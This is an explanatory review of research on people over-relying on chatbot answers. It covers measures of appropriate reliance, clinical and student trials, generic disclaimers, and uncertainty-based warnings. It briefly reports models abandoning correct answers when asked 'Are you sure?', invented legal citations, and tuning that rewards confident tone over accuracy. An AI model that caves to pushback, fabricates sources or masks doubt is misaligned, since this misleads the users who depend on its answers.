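# Warnings and adjustable safety limits against over-reliance on generative AI: how they work and whether they help

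## What is over-reliance on generative AI, and how is it measured?

Generative AI systems produce text, code or images in reply to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to predict what comes next in a text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers then tune these models on human ratings. People ask chatbots about medicine, law, homework and travel. The chatbots usually answer in complete, confident sentences, but some answers are wrong. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination.

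Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong or worse than what the person would have produced alone. For example, a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole is over-relying on the tool. Under-reliance means rejecting output that would have improved the result. Appropriate reliance means accepting good output and rejecting bad output, which requires being able to tell them apart.

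Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace the problem back to research on automation, where Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it listed over-reliance among the risks. It expected the risk to grow as models improved, because mistakes would become harder for ordinary users to detect and rising trust would make people less likely to check. OpenAI also suspected that the model's tendency to hedge could increase over-reliance, because users might come to trust a system that sounded careful.

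### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The difference between trust and reliance matters when measuring either, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose, and reliance as behavior. In its example, you may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is your best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI advisers and cites earlier findings that people accept advice despite reservations about the system giving it, which they may do simply to save time.

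A questionnaire about trust is a poor way to measure whether people accept wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Someone may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them.

What counts as "appropriate" reliance also depends on whether the AI's errors follow a pattern that a person could detect. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the errors are random, judging each answer separately has no benefit. The best policy is then to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never to follow it if it is worse.

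Whether following a wrong AI answer counts as over-reliance can depend on whether a study judges the outcome or the strategy. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, illustrates this with an example from Fok and Weld. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time at some task and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, but the AI is wrong, a study that judges the outcome would count this as over-reliance, even though following the AI was the sensible strategy. Most experiments judge the outcome, so when an AI is very accurate, some of what they count as over-reliance is bad luck.

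### Why the errors are hard to notice

Checking a long answer takes effort, so people look for shortcuts. According to Passi and colleagues, users often treat the fluency, length and speed of an answer as signs that it is accurate. These signs are unreliable, since a language model produces fluent text whether or not the content is true. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) makes the same point about confidence and rhetorical coherence, which right and wrong answers can share.

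Training probably makes this worse. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the people who rate answers during tuning often prefer confident-sounding ones regardless of whether they are correct, so tuning can reward confidence over accuracy. Models also learn to imitate the form of expert writing, including citations. In one case, lawyers filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that did not exist. Invented citations look like real ones, so readers have to look them up to tell the difference. Asking the chatbot to confirm its answer is no substitute, as Passi and colleagues describe models that apologised for a correct answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" and then gave a wrong one.

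It is uncertain, though, how much of the problem comes from fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this influence a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. Its clearest evidence on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information, comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category from the standard rating scale. The suggestions came from a simulated AI that the radiologists took for a new product. The first 10 were all correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced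 ones. A bare label was enough to mislead most of them, so making chatbots sound less confident is unlikely to remove the problem on its own.

### A trial with trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether physicians who had been taught how language models fail would still over-rely on them. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult unmodified recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. Using the AI was optional, and both groups also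 had conventional diagnostic resources. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing each participant's group, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%.

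These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the whole loss came from the altered cases, it was about 28 points per altered case. That is a large effect for physicians who had just been taught to be critical, although the sample of 44 was small.

The trial cannot show how much of the gap is over-reliance, because the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without AI. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis unaided might get it right with sound advice but still miss it with flawed advice. Her result would widen the gap even though the flawed advice had not talked her out of a correct diagnosis. The trial report attributes the loss to automation bias, and some of it surely is, but separating doctors whom the AI misled from those it merely failed to help would require knowing what each would have answered alone.

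### The two-stage experiment

Most researchers now use a two-stage experiment, in which the participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. The design comes from older research on how people use advice from other people. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used it.

Cases are informative only when the person's first answer differs from the advice, because the person must then choose between them. With a right-or-wrong question, there are four possible results.

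| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected good advice (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected bad advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Accepted bad advice (over-reliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If someone gives the same wrong answer before and after seeing the same wrong advice, the advice may have reassured them, but it did not change their answer. Older studies count that case as over-reliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten studies took the older approach and ten took the newer one. A figure for over-reliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases it includes.

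Over-reliance is also harder to define when questions have more than two options, because the person and the AI can both be wrong in different ways. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used five-option questions from the American law school admission test and counted a switch from one wrong option to another as over-reliance. They reasoned that the advice hadn't improved the answer, so the participant would have done better to keep thinking and perhaps learn something.

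The two-stage design makes people think about the problem and commit to an answer before the AI can influence them, which many chatbot users don't do. Bo and colleagues chose it partly because their participants were paid online workers with no stake in the questions, who might otherwise have copied the advice and artificially raised the measured over-reliance. But they also concede that answering first may itself act as an intervention. Two-stage results may well understate over-reliance among people who open a chatbot before forming a view of their own.

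### The measures

Two rates summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of good advice that the person accepts:

relative AI reliance = good advice accepted ÷ (good advice accepted + good advice rejected)

Relative self-reliance is the share of bad advice that the person rejects:

relative self-reliance = bad advice rejected ÷ (bad advice rejected + bad advice accepted)

A low score on relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and a low score on relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. Someone who always judged correctly would score 100% on both. Bo and colleagues also combine the two into a ratio, the rate of accepting good advice divided by the rate of accepting bad advice:

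appropriate reliance ratio = relative AI reliance ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

At a ratio of 1, a person accepts good and bad advice at the same rate, whatever that rate is, so they do no better than chance at telling the two apart. A ratio above 1 indicates some ability to do so.

Numerical estimates need something else, because people can move part of the way towards the advice. Weight of advice measures how far they go:

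weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If you guess that a jar holds 400 beans, the AI suggests 600 and you settle on 500, your weight of advice is 0.5. Zero means you ignored the advice, and 1 means you adopted the AI's estimate. Weight of advice measures how far you moved toward the advice, but not whether you should have.

Weight of advice is also sensitive to choices that readers of a study rarely notice, such as how far people must move towards the advice to count as relying on it. In Bo and colleagues' jar-counting task, 79.7% of trials counted as reliance if any real movement was enough, 60.7% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they had to adopt the advice almost entirely. The measure can also produce extreme values when the first guess and the advice are nearly the same. One participant guessed 600, saw advice of 544 and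 finished on 4,480, which gave a weight of advice of −69.3. The researchers excluded such extreme values.

### Why less over-reliance can mean worse decisions

Suppose a user receives 100 good and 100 bad pieces of advice, and accepts 80 of the good and 60 of the bad. The designers then add the same warning to every answer, and the user becomes warier of all advice, accepting 60 good pieces and 45 bad. The numbers in this table are invented, and a "right decision" means accepting good advice or rejecting bad advice. The last two rows show a warning that reduces acceptance of bad advice only, and a user who accepts almost nothing.

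| | Good advice accepted (of 100) | Bad advice accepted (of 100) | Ratio | Right decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80 | 60 | 1.33 | 120 |
| Blunt warning | 60 | 45 | 1.33 | 115 |
| Well-aimed warning | 80 | 45 | 1.78 | 135 |
| Near-total refusal | 10 | 5 | 2.00 | 105 |

The blunt warning cut over-reliance by a quarter, which would count as a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. But the ratio did not change, because the user was no better at telling good advice from bad. Right decisions fell from 120 to 115, since the warning prevented 15 mistaken acceptances and caused 20 mistaken rejections. These numbers are invented, but Bo and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with 400 people, where the three interventions they compared generally reduced over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance.

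In the last row, a person who rejects nearly all of the AI's suggestions gets the best ratio in the table but makes the fewest right decisions. Studies therefore need to report the two underlying rates alongside the ratio.

The value of a blunt warning depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. At the same acceptance rates, if 900 of 1,000 pieces of advice are good, the warning lowers the number of right decisions from 760 to 595. If only 300 are good, it raises the number from 520 to 565. With equal amounts of good and bad advice, the warning is still worthwhile if accepting a bad answer does over a third more harm than rejecting a good one. That is more plausible for a drug dose than for a restaurant recommendation.

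For the same reason, percentages from these experiments do not carry over to daily life. The researchers decide how often the AI is wrong, and they tend to choose a high rate, such as three cases in six for the Pakistani doctors and half of the advice in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of accuracy cues with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, also planted errors in three of six cases. The results describe how people respond to the AI's errors, but not how often they would encounter them in daily life.

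All of these measures also assume that an answer is either right or wrong and that the person either accepts or rejects it. Conversations with chatbots seldom fit these assumptions. An answer may be partly right, or there may be no agreed right answer, as with career advice. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who accepts a model's argument but does not follow its recommendation has relied on it. They suggest tracking how much generated text remains in a final draft, how influence builds up over a conversation, and whether users eventually reach their goals. Raees and Papangelis likewise describe measures for generative AI as underexplored, and the firmest evidence so far comes from tasks with known right answers.

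### Doubting, checking and relying

A person's final answer also doesn't show how they reached it. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that studies often treat as one. Scepticism is recognising that an AI's answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is checking it against another source. Reliance is whether the AI's answer affects what the person decides.

Any of these can occur without the others. You can doubt an answer but use it anyway because you are short of time. You can also check an answer and miss the error, which is why Blanchard and colleagues want attempted and successful verification recorded separately. And you can reject an answer on a hunch, without finding out whether anything was wrong with it. That rejection may be counted as good judgement if the answer happened to be wrong, or as under-reliance if it happened to be right.

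Studies mostly measure reliance, the end of the process. Of the 18 studies Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine scepticism. When a warning fails in a study that measures only reliance, it is often impossible to say why. People may not have noticed the warning, or they may have grown suspicious but had no practical way to check. A more visible warning would address the first problem, and an easy route to a reliable source would address the second. One experiment in the review found that telling people about AI's weaknesses as a source made them more sceptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

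Designers have tried to interrupt this process at different points. A just-in-time warning appears only when something about the answer, the task or the user suggests raised risk, and is meant to make people doubt the answers that warrant it. A trust-adaptive intervention switches on only when the user's trust seems very high or very low, partly to avoid warning fatigue, in which people pay less attention to warnings that are repeated or often unfounded. A safety bound is a limit the system enforces on what an AI may say or do, and it can work even if the user never becomes suspicious.

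## Does a general notice that AI can make mistakes change what people do?

A general notice warns users that the AI can make mistakes, in the same words for every answer. ChatGPT's has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." This is the cheapest measure a company can take, because nobody has to work out which answers are wrong. But because the notice never changes, it gives users no information about the particular answer they are reading. It can improve their decisions only if it prompts them to check the answer or think harder about what they already know. If it just makes them warier of every answer, it has the same effect as the blunt warning in the earlier invented example.

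### A trial with medical students

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three written cases, each deliberately made ambiguous with signs of two diagnoses, and chose between the two. The student then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change the answer. A randomly chosen group saw the notice displayed prominently with the explanation, and the rest saw the explanation alone.

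Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the notice and 15.9% with it. The odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean no difference. Given the 15.3% rate without the notice, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 8% to 32% with it. The trial therefore can't rule out that the notice halves the influence of the advice or doubles it, so the word "Fail" in the paper's title overstates the result.

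Kıyak and colleagues think the students trusted ChatGPT so little from the start that a notice could hardly lower that trust, and describe this as a behavioural floor. Their evidence is an average weight of advice of 0.15, half the 0.30 that an earlier meta-analysis found for advice in general. The comparison is loose because the measure is meant for numerical estimates. On a question with two options, people either switch or they don't, so weight of advice can only be 1 or 0, and its average is the share who switched. The students did not follow the advice often, but a notice could still have lowered the 15% rate somewhat.

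The trial also can't show whether the notice helped students tell good advice from bad. The cases had no clearly wrong diagnosis, so a student who switched wasn't obviously over-relying on the AI. The notice may have affected how students thought. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the group with the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the group without it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

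### Rating true and false answers

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, which did use answers that were plainly true or false. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, and had GPT-3.5 write a true answer, a subtly false one and a blatantly false one to each. In one example, the true answer gave a colour as white, the subtly false one as pale violet and the blatantly false one as neon green.

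The 419 American participants each rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of them saw the line "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer. The researchers counted a false answer as detected if the participant rated it 1 or 2.

| Type of answer | Average rating, no notice | Average rating, notice | Detected as false, no notice | Detected as false, notice |
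|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | | |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

The notice lowered people's ratings of false answers, both subtle and blatant, without changing their ratings of true ones, so people became slightly better at telling the two apart. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in ratings of subtle fabrications and 2% for blatant ones. Even with the notice, people detected fewer than 40% of the subtle fabrications, which is the share they would have detected by clicking at random.

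The study's conditions also made the notice more likely to work. The researchers had deliberately made two thirds of the answers false, and participants' only task was to judge the answers. Nahar and colleagues add that their participants, paid online workers who tend to be educated and comfortable with technology, may have been better than most people at recognising falsehoods once prompted to look for them.

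The notice affected how participants rated the answers more than what they did with them. Besides rating each answer, participants could press buttons to like, dislike or share it. Those who saw the notice disliked false answers more often, but liked and shared them about as often as those who didn't see it.

### Reminders inside an AI tutor's replies

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested a warning placed within the conversation. In a database course at a Canadian university in 2024, 199 students worked on an assignment with a tutor built on GPT-4. For some of them, the tutor had hidden instructions to end each reply with a reminder of its limitations, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy". The students answered a hard question alone, consulted the tutor and then revised their answer. The assignment counted towards a bonus on their course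 grade, which gave them a reason to take it seriously.

The tutor was bad at this question. Students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers, while their confidence in the answer rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 marks, and those who did not lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminders also changed fewer parts of their answers (1.04 against 1.26), but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19).

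Bo, Kumar and colleagues write in their discussion that the disclaimers improved performance, but their statistics only suggest this, and a larger study is needed to test it. Even a firm result would not show that students had become better at telling good advice from bad, because the tutor's advice on this question was mostly bad. The model was also instructed to add the reminder, and that instruction may have changed the rest of its reply.

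The one statistically significant difference was that students who saw reminders wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22. They may have been explaining their problem more carefully or challenging what they had read, though word count is a rough measure of either.

### A misleading article

People also read AI-written articles outside any chat. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave American adults a one-sided article that ChatGPT had written and the researchers had edited. It argued for trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some readers saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article. All readers then did a one-minute word puzzle and rated how much they agreed with seven statements on the subject.

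The first experiment had 603 participants, about 100 in each of six groups. The disclaimer made no significant difference to trust in AI-generated information (p = 0.109) or to agreement with the article's claims (p = 0.638). A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. For agreement, the data were 5.78 times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one, which statisticians call moderate evidence. For trust, the ratio was only 1.57, so the disclaimer may have lowered trust a little.

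A longer warning, 174 words shown before the article, lowered readers' trust but did not significantly lower their agreement. It explained that AI systems absorb human biases and can produce outright falsehoods.

Spearing and colleagues suspected that these readers had become wary but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. In a second experiment, with 620 people and a new article containing invented experts and statistics, they gave some readers a 77-word debunking. In it, they told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and gave the main criticisms of the theory. The debunking reduced agreement, but not significantly more than the general passage about AI did. Among readers who saw both, agreement was statistically indistinguishable from that of people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

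Agreement with an economic theory is an imperfect measure of over-reliance, since people already hold political views on it. Every version of the AI article was also misleading, so the experiments can't show whether a warning would have made people doubt a sound article. But the debunking worked by giving people information about the particular text, which a general notice doesn't do.

### Why the results differ

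One possible reason is how much people trusted the AI to begin with. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants. When participants got no feedback on their answers, an assistant that had consistently argued for the wrong answer still persuaded them 48% of the time. People like that rely on AI much more than Kıyak's students did, so there is more reliance for a notice to reduce. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found hard and the assistant could argue its case for up to five minutes.

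But low starting trust doesn't explain everything. The students in the database course rated their trust in chatbots' answers at only 3.15 out of 7, about as sceptical as one could expect of regular users, yet after using a bad tutor they gave worse answers and were more confident in them. If there is a floor, it can't be found by asking people how much they trust chatbots.

The studies also measured different things. Nahar's participants only had to say what they believed, and belief seems easier to shift than behaviour. Within some experiments, people rated false answers lower but still shared them, or trusted AI less but still agreed with its article. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people about 15 invented medical chats and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Accuracy, tone and disclaimers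 varied together across those chats, so the disclaimers' effect is hard to isolate.

The position of the notice may help to explain the tutor result, because a fixed footer is easy to ignore, while a reminder inside the reply is part of what the user reads. Position can't easily explain the two null results, since Kıyak and colleagues displayed their notice prominently and Spearing and colleagues put theirs directly after the article. If people saw the message in those experiments and it changed little, small print will probably do no better. Few studies compare placements directly. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports an exploratory survey of 52 people, which found no significant difference in how much people felt influenced by a small line, a bold line or a banner. But people who had seen no disclaimer gave nearly the same ratings, so the question probably wasn't measuring influence.

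The most important factor seems to be whether people can recognise the error once they look for it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which participants played doctors and sorted images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. Almost anyone can do this unaided. A simulated, non-generative AI made suggestions that were systematically wrong.

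In the first experiment, people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad suggestions less than people who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. In the second, a general message about possible errors and biases made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. A general warning can therefore change behavior as well as stated belief. In the third, which used an easy task, warned participants still made more errors than a group that worked without AI, so the warning undid only part of the harm from the bad suggestions.

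The other results mostly fit this explanation. Readers need no training to doubt a neon green answer, and in Nahar's experiment the notice lowered ratings somewhat more for blatant fabrications than for subtle ones. Kıyak's cases contained no error to find, and Spearing's readers would have needed to know some economics. The explanation is still an inference from separate experiments, which differed in many other ways.

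Urging people to be sceptical does not reliably help. *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments in which some participants were told to distrust an AI that classified material for them and to check each piece of its advice. Overall, they were no better at telling right classifications from wrong ones than participants who had only received information about the AI. The instruction showed a benefit in one experiment, while the results of two others leaned slightly the other way.

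Feedback had a much larger effect. When Jones and colleagues told participants after each conversation whether they had answered correctly, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time instead of 48%. They had learned from their own results that this assistant was unreliable, which is far more specific than a general notice that AI can make mistakes. Most chatbot users never get such feedback, or get it too late to use.

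### How well the review's verdict holds up

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. This conclusion is based on few experiments, as only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general notice: Kıyak's, Spearing's and the 400-person comparison by Bo, Wan and Anderson. The table does not include Nahar's experiment or the tutor study, which are both more favourable to notices.

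With those added, "mixed" and "weak" still describe the evidence well. The clearest benefit from a notice on chatbot answers was about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, under favourable conditions. Calling general notices the "weakest" measure is harder to defend, because other researchers tested the other measures on different people, with different tasks and error rates. The 400-person comparison tested a disclaimer directly against two alternatives, and the disclaimer did better than "weakest" would suggest.

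A general notice is easy to add and probably worth including when readers can judge an answer themselves but need a reminder to do so. When they can't, as with an unfamiliar diagnosis or an invented statistic, a company has little reason to think the notice protects them, even if it helps the company legally.

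## How does a system know when to warn, and do timely, specific warnings work better?

A just-in-time warning appears with only some answers, so the system needs a way to choose which ones. Such a warning has four parts: a signal that an answer is risky, a threshold at which the system warns, a message, and a place on the screen. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested a search tool for car buyers that has all four. When a user asks about a car, a language model writes an answer containing measurements, such as 47.2. The risk signal is the probability that the model assigned to the "47" while writing it. If that probability is 50% or lower, the tool colours the measurement red, with no other message.

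Any of the four parts can fail. The signal may be only weakly related to whether the number is true, and an oversensitive threshold may turn half the page red. Users may misread the colour, or understand it but have no way to check the number.

### Where the risk signal comes from

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next token is, and software can turn these probabilities into a score for each word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used this formula:

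uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

If a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its uncertainty is 0.4. The signal requires little extra computation because the model calculates the probabilities anyway, but companies don't always release them. Spatharioti's team had to use GPT-3, which was already outdated, because OpenAI did not offer token probabilities for GPT-3.5 at the time.

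Token probability is also a poor proxy for truth. As Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *I'm Not Sure, But*, it measures how likely the model is to write a particular token next, whereas users want to know how likely the answer is to be correct. If a sentence could equally well begin "The doctor" or "The physician", each word gets a middling probability although both are right. A popular misconception may get a high probability because the training text repeats it. A model can also give a real figure that answers a different question. In the first of two experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues, GPT-3.5 tended to give a Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up when the task called for the space with the seats down. That figure could easily get a high probability, since it is a true fact about the car.

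For some tasks, developers can base warnings on something more useful than the model's probabilities. Spatharioti and colleagues cite a programming study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code the model had given a low probability.

Another option is to ask the model how sure it is. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, using 49 different prompts. The models seldom expressed doubt or certainty unless a prompt asked for it. When they did, most of them used confident phrases more often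 than doubtful ones. The wording carried some information, but not enough to rely on, as 47% of the confidently worded answers were wrong, compared with 68% of the doubtfully worded ones. Newer models make fewer errors on such questions, so these rates are out of date, but the cause that Zhou's team identified may still be present.

Training on human ratings teaches a model to leave out expressions of doubt, which could serve as warnings. The team tested a reward model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. It gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In the rating data, people marked down doubt but did not favour emphatic confidence over plain statements.

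A third signal is agreement among repeated answers. The method in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) has the model answer the same question ten times with some randomness, and a second model then judges which answers mean the same thing. The measure of disagreement is semantic entropy. In its simplest form, with p as the share of answers in each group:

semantic entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all groups)

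If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. Answers that differ only in wording, such as "doctor" and "physician", are grouped together, so they don't raise the entropy. But the system has to generate ten answers instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look reliable.

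When a chatbot retrieves documents before it answers, a fourth check is whether the answer matches those documents. *HalluDetect* (2025), which covers chatbots in the legal domain, describes a false alarm in which the detector flagged an email address as invented because it was missing from the retrieved documents, although the user had supplied it earlier in the chat. The check can also miss errors, because an answer that copies a mistake from a document will pass.

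The last signal is the type of task, rather than the individual answer. Developers can test a system on many kinds of task and attach a warning to those where it often fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter whose users learn that it wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. These warnings only cover failures that follow a pattern and that the developers have already found.

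### Why most warnings can be false alarms

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore flags 40 wrong answers and 95 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or 30%, are right, and 10 errors pass unmarked. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 19 times as many sound answers as wrong ones. In general:

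share of warnings that are right = errors caught ÷ (errors caught + sound answers flagged)

Such warnings can still be useful. Marked answers are wrong 30% of the time, compared with 5% of all answers and about 1% of unmarked ones. If checking an answer takes two minutes and always reveals any error, someone who checks only the marked answers spends under seven minutes per error found, compared with 40 minutes for someone who checks everything. The warnings therefore save a lot of work for people who would otherwise check every answer, but they are a nuisance to those who wouldn't check any.

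Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The first and last rows of this table show how the same detector might perform at other thresholds, again with invented numbers.

| Threshold | Errors caught (of 50) | Sound answers flagged (of 950) | Warnings that are right | Errors left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 45 | 190 | 19% | 5 |
| As above | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
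| Strict | 30 | 19 | 61% | 20 |

A sensitive threshold makes sense when a missed error is far worse than a needless check, provided that people keep responding to the warnings. A system can also let users choose the threshold. One display that Villavicencio's team tested let users set how uncertain a word must be before the display highlights it.

As the chatbot gets better, a smaller share of the same detector's warnings are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector produces 8 true warnings and 99 false ones, so 7% of its warnings are right. If half of the answers are wrong, as in many experiments, 89% are right. Warnings in those experiments may therefore be right far more often than the same detector's warnings would be in daily use.

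Published figures suggest that the invented detector is fairly good. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compared several ways of detecting errors in long answers from two of Meta's 2024 Llama models. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, semantic entropy caught 24% to 29% of the errors, and measures based on token probability caught 29% to 37%. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to spot errors from a model's internal activity, caught 62% to 78%. These rates apply to items within an answer, not to whole answers. If they carried over to the example, semantic entropy would catch only 12 to 14 of the 50 errors and still raise 95 false alarms.

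Detection also depends on the kind of error. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic detector of wrong financial figures with human judgements on 50 samples. The detector caught 98.9% of the overt errors, with a false-alarm rate of 13%, but missed 46.6% of a subtler kind. Most of its false alarms on overt errors were figures that a model had copied correctly from the source but written in a different format.

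Having a second AI judge the first doesn't remove the problem. In *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), an AI judge checked whether generated code used the functions of other software correctly. In one set of code, half the items it flagged were actually valid, and it missed eight real errors in each of the two sets. A checker that did not rely on probabilistic judgement raised no false alarms, but it missed some errors, such as an invented function with the same name as a real one. This kind of check is only possible where a complete list of correct answers exists, as it does for software functions but not for medical advice.

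### Do people read an unmarked answer as approved?

The ten unmarked errors in the example could do extra harm if users assume that the system has checked any answer without a warning. Zhou and colleagues found that people treat a plain statement as a confident one. They showed 25 participants trivia questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on nearly 90% of replies that began with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", nearly 90% of those with no such phrase, and about 10% of those that began doubtfully.

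That doesn't show that the doubtful replies made the plain ones look safer. Testing this requires comparing unmarked answers from a system that sometimes warns with unmarked answers from a system that never does. The experiment by Kim and colleagues allows this comparison. Its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft Copilot's replies in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

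| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

These percentages are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, not raw averages.

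People didn't seem to take a missing hedge as approval. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, the groups whose AI sometimes hedged got 43.6% and 32.8% right, compared with 33.0% for the group whose AI never hedged. They should have done worse than that group if they had read a missing hedge as approval. But this was an exploratory analysis, and eight questions with random hedges gave people little chance to learn what a missing hedge meant.

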